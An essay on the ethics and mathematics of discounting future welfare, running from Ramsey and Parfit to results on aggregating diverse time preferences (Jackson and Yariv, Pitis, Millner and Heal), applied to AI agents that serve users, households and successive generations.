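In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones and called discounting them "ethically indefensible". Sidgwick (1907) had already argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that when someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. The only difference he allowed was that we are less certain how our actions will affect people in the future.

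The philosopher Derek Parfit developed this position in the most detail. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than hundreds of millions of deaths in 400 years. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he points out that nobody would discount harms by some percentage per yard of distance, and he sees no better reason to discount them per year.

Parfit accepts that later effects often deserve less weight in practice. A radiation leak in 400 years may kill fewer people because medicine has improved. Our successors may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. And it costs less today to fund compensation for an injury in 20 years than for one next year, because the money can earn interest for longer. But these reasons don't grow stronger at a constant rate, and they can stop applying. If nobody is going to pay the compensation, the later injury is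 just as bad as the earlier one. An agent that represents all these reasons with one discount factor will keep discounting even when they no longer apply.

None of this shows that people may not discount their own future pleasures. The argument is about decisions that affect someone else.

### The demands of impartiality

Treating all generations equally can require people to save most of their income. Ramsey calculated that a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, and admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), Arrow uses a version of Ramsey's model in which the best share of income to save is 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, every generation should save two-thirds of its income. Arrow considers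 this unacceptable and concludes that some pure time preference is justified, tentatively about 1% a year.

Parfit replies that a limit on sacrifice is not a discount rate. If the same sacrifice could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later, the worry about sacrifice would give us no reason to prevent the small one instead, but a discount rate might.

Arrow's model supports Parfit. With a discount rate of ρ and a return on savings of α, the best share to save is (1 − ρ/α)/θ. If savings earn 5%, Arrow's discount rate of 1% lowers the share only from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 20% would take a discount rate of 3.5%, at which a harm in 200 years keeps about 0.1% of its weight. A discount rate high enough to spare the present generation from very high saving therefore also removes almost all concern for the distant future.

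Arrow also suggests something closer to a limit on sacrifice. Each generation could give full weight to its own welfare and the same smaller weight to the welfare of every later generation. But each generation would then want more saving from the next one than the next one will choose to do. Arrow treats saving as a game between generations and finds that the outcome can look as if every generation discounted at a constant rate, although none of them does.

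### Special ties

Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers. Parfit grants that this could justify giving more weight to our children than to our grandchildren, but doubts that it could justify giving more to the fifteenth generation than to the sixteenth. He also denies that this permission extends to serious harms. If fallout from a nuclear test would kill several people, it would be wrong for a government to move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners.

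In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen defends what he calls discounting for kinship. Special ties seem to matter when we inflict harm, since it would be worse to divert a runaway trolley towards your own child than towards a stranger. Mogensen agrees that the discount rate must fall over time, because our distant descendants should never count for less than strangers alive today. A falling rate makes preferences time inconsistent, but he argues that we can reasonably demand consistency from one person but not from successive generations with different loyalties.

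The comparison with strangers severely limits the discount. At a rate of 1.5% a year, one person today would count as much as about 1,710 people in 500 years. To justify that by kinship, we would also have to count one of our relatives as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive. Kinship also gives people in rich countries no reason to favour the present inhabitants of poor countries over future ones, because they are equally unrelated to both.

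Mogensen answers the last point by considering humanity as a whole, since everyone born later will descend from someone alive today. He concedes that this doesn't remove the limit on the discount. We could still ask how we would treat strangers discovered on another planet.

This seems a good argument for a modest discount over the next few generations, but it offers little support for a constant γ. It also depends on who is deciding, because an AI agent has no grandchildren and could discount for kinship only on behalf of particular people. An agent advising a family might reasonably do so, but one allocating vaccines between unrelated families could not use the same ties to justify a discount.

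### Respect for what people prefer

Another defence is that a government should respect its citizens' time preferences, whatever they are. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes growing support for this view among economic theorists. Parfit replies that this view confuses the question of whether a community may care less about the distant future with the question of whether its government should overrule it if it does. Even if a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war, that wouldn't make the war right.

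The reply doesn't settle whether to overrule people, which is the question an agent faces when it acts for somebody else. Deference is also easier to defend when the user bears the consequences, but people who will live with a decision's results in 2150 can't take part in making it now.

### A user who regrets being impatient

Suppose an assistant manages a user's savings. Saving $100 lowers the user's utility by 100 units that month and raises it by 150 units in retirement. The user gives full weight to the current month and half weight to everything later. In January, saving immediately is worth −100 + 75, or −25, while saving in February is worth −50 + 75, or 25. The user therefore tells the assistant to start in February. The same calculation leads the user to postpone again each month, and by the end of the year the user has saved nothing.

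By the user's own judgment in January, saving from February to December would have been worth 275 units, and even saving in all twelve months would have been worth 250. An assistant that obeys every monthly instruction leaves the user with a result that they considered much worse in January and in most of the months that followed.

There is still a strong case for obeying the user. The money is theirs, and the assistant may not be able to tell regrettable impatience from a good reason to change the plan, such as a broken boiler. The January plan isn't obviously wiser, either, because it is easy in January to commit money that won't be given up until February. And if an agent may overrule its users for their own good, they will find it harder to correct the agent when its judgement is wrong.

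The case for following the user's considered preference is that the monthly instructions defeat the user's own aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of decisions can serve a person's large, ongoing concerns very badly. An assistant that inferred goals only from this user's behaviour would also fail to serve the user's aims, because it would wrongly conclude that the user didn't want to save.

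Some philosophers doubt that a person stays unified enough over time for one set of concerns to have authority over their whole life. Mogensen notes that on Parfit's own view of personal identity, a rational person's preferences can be time inconsistent. But this doesn't clearly favour deferring to the user's present impatience. If the user in retirement will be almost a different person, acting on that impatience harms somebody else, and Parfit's objection to discounting applies.

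The assistant can avoid much of this conflict by asking at the right time. In January, it could offer to set up automatic transfers from February that the user can cancel with a month's notice. The user would accept, because a February transfer is worth 25 units in January. In February, it would be too late to stop that month's transfer, and the user would not want to cancel March's, which is still a month away. An exception for emergencies would cover the boiler. If the user understood the offer and refused it, the assistant should probably defer.

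A user who discounts steeply but at a constant rate never reverses a plan, so the assistant has no earlier preference to appeal to. It can point out how much money the user will have at 70, but if it saved more than the user wanted, it would be imposing someone else's patience on the user.

### Averaging two people's patience

An agent that serves several people can reverse its preferences over time even if none of them would do so alone. Suppose a household robot serves Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9 per step, and Bob, whose discount factor is 0.99. They value the same things, and the robot gives their preferences equal weight, so it weights a reward t steps away by (0.9ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ)/2.

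| Steps away | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Average weight | Group's discount factor for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.965 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.978 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.990 |

The group's discount factor starts halfway between Alice's and Bob's, then rises towards Bob's, because Alice cares so little about distant steps that Bob's preferences determine the group's choices there.

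Suppose the robot can collect 100 units at step 20 or 104 units at step 21. At step 0 it plans to wait, because the group's discount factor between those steps is 0.978 and 104 × 0.978 is about 101.7. At step 20 the discount factor for the next step is 0.945 again, so the 104 units are worth only 98.3 and the robot takes the 100. Its plan changed even though Alice preferred the 100 units throughout and Bob preferred the 104. Step 20 had become the present, so Alice now cared about it as much as Bob did.

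*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that a weighted sum of this kind is always present-biased if people's discount factors differ. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting. In 2001, Martin Weitzman similarly showed that averaging over different opinions about the right discount rate produces a rate that declines with time.

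Jackson and Yariv also prove a broader result. Suppose a group always chooses an option when every member prefers it, and no single member dictates the group's choices. If the members' discount factors differ, the group's choices must be time inconsistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense. Majority voting doesn't help, because it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A compromise discount factor would keep the group consistent, but it could make the group reject a plan that everyone wants. Suppose a plan gives the household 892 units now, takes away 1,890 at the next step and gives it 1,000 at the step after. Alice and Bob both value this plan at +1, but a robot with a constant γ of 0.945 values it at about −1 and rejects it.

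### Pitis's theorem

Economists had studied groups that share a stream of consumption. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to combine several people's preferences or several goals of one person. He sets these conditions:

- Each objective, and the combined preference, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and is time consistent.
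- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference. Pitis calls this Pareto indifference.
- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and every objective can affect the result.

If discount factors can differ, no method meets all these conditions with Markov rewards.

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that, under expected utility and Pareto indifference, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. If Alice finds two futures equally good but Bob does not, the group's preference between them comes entirely from Bob. Putting the same step in front of both futures multiplies the difference in their value to Bob by his discount factor, 0.99, so the group's discount factor must also be 0.99. But the same argument gives 0.9 for two futures that differ in value only for Alice, so the group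 can't have a single discount factor.

Pitis illustrates the problem with an example called the "Procrastinator's Peril". A person can work or play each day. A day of play gives 0.5 units of reward, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the discounted sum of its play rewards to the discounted sum of its work rewards.

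| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The person's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow they face the same choice with the same values, so they play again. They end up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

To fix this, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, while playing once more first is worth about 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

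The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, which is far less than its whole history. If the discount factors are constant, it could calculate these numbers from a count of the steps so far. The reward is Markov once the state includes these numbers, though not in the original states.

### Why the patient gain control

The repair gradually transfers influence to whoever is most patient. If Alice and Bob begin with equal weights, Alice's share is 13% after 20 steps and less than 1% after 50.

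An agent unsure of its shutdown risk also grows more patient as it survives, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. But 50 steps in Alice's household provide no evidence that her preferences were mistaken, so the loss of influence needs another justification.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, derive the same rule for the weights and show that it is equivalent to giving each person a fixed weight and counting their utility from the starting date. An impatient person gets more of what they want early on and less later.

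Millner and Heal give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignores the past would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make their shares equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. A planner who follows the time-consistent rule leaves Bertha's money alone.

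The planner who ignores the past satisfies time invariance, which means that preferences don't depend on the date. The planner who leaves the money alone gives up time invariance to remain time consistent. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv reach their conclusion about inconsistency only because they assume time invariance.

The distinction also affects how to interpret the experimental evidence. When Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of a group, about three-quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2% appeared time consistent. But the participants chose once between fixed options and never revisited a plan later. Millner and Heal therefore argue that such choices show a failure of stationarity, but not whether these people would have kept to their plans.

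### When the people change

Both twins were there from the start, so Ada had already enjoyed her share when her influence declined. An agent that serves successive generations can't justify the decline this way. Suppose it manages a country's oil revenue for a century and steadily shifts influence towards the patient. An impatient citizen born in year 80 would have almost no say, despite having enjoyed none of the early spending. The people who set the first weights would in effect control the fund indefinitely.

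Pitis considers this a strong case against using time consistency to settle policy over long periods. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent updates the weights as before but then mixes in some of the current generation's weights at every step. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old weights the agent keeps.

In his example, a person's taste changes over ten days, from playing constantly to playing once every ten days. The last column shows the value of each plan according to the person's preferences on the first day.

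| η | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first day's planner loses less than 0.1% of the value of the ideal plan, and later preferences still take over eventually. The loss is small because even the more patient objective has a discount factor of 0.9, which leaves about 0.5% of a reward's weight after 50 steps. With Bob's discount factor of 0.99, about 61% would remain, so a patient founder who handed over control after 50 steps could lose much more.

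Each way of combining time preferences gives up something different.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, renewed at every step | Time consistency |
| Weights that shrink by each person's own discount factor | Time invariance, and with it a Markov reward in the original states |
| One constant compromise discount factor | Some options that everyone prefers |
| One person's preferences for the whole group | Everyone else's influence |
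| Historical discounting | Some time consistency, and some of the founders' control |

Much of the difficulty comes from treating two kinds of impatience as one. Citizens may be impatient about their own lives, and they may also think that later generations matter less. Millner and Heal describe a planner who separates the two by discounting each person's welfare at that person's own rate from birth and setting each generation's weight on ethical grounds. Suppose a person born 70 years from now is harmed at age 30. If that person discounts at 3% a year, the harm keeps about 40% of its weight before the planner applies the generation's weight. If today's citizens applied the same rate from the present, it would keep only about 5%.

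This rule is time consistent, and it lets an agent respect people's impatience about their own lives without making later generations bear the consequences. But it requires the people alive today to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal doubt that real governments would do this, and expect each generation to decide by its own views. Each generation may then reverse the previous one's plans, which Mogensen defends on the grounds that successive generations are different people. But a single agent that worked for all of them would have to carry out these reversals, and might build a dam for one generation and dismantle it for the next.

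Somebody must also choose how much weight each generation gets. If all generations get equal weight and the future has no end, Arrow's worry about sacrifice applies again, and so does Diamond's conflict between treating all periods equally and always counting an improvement as better. Giving later generations less weight avoids both problems, but people who will never meet those generations would have to decide how much less.
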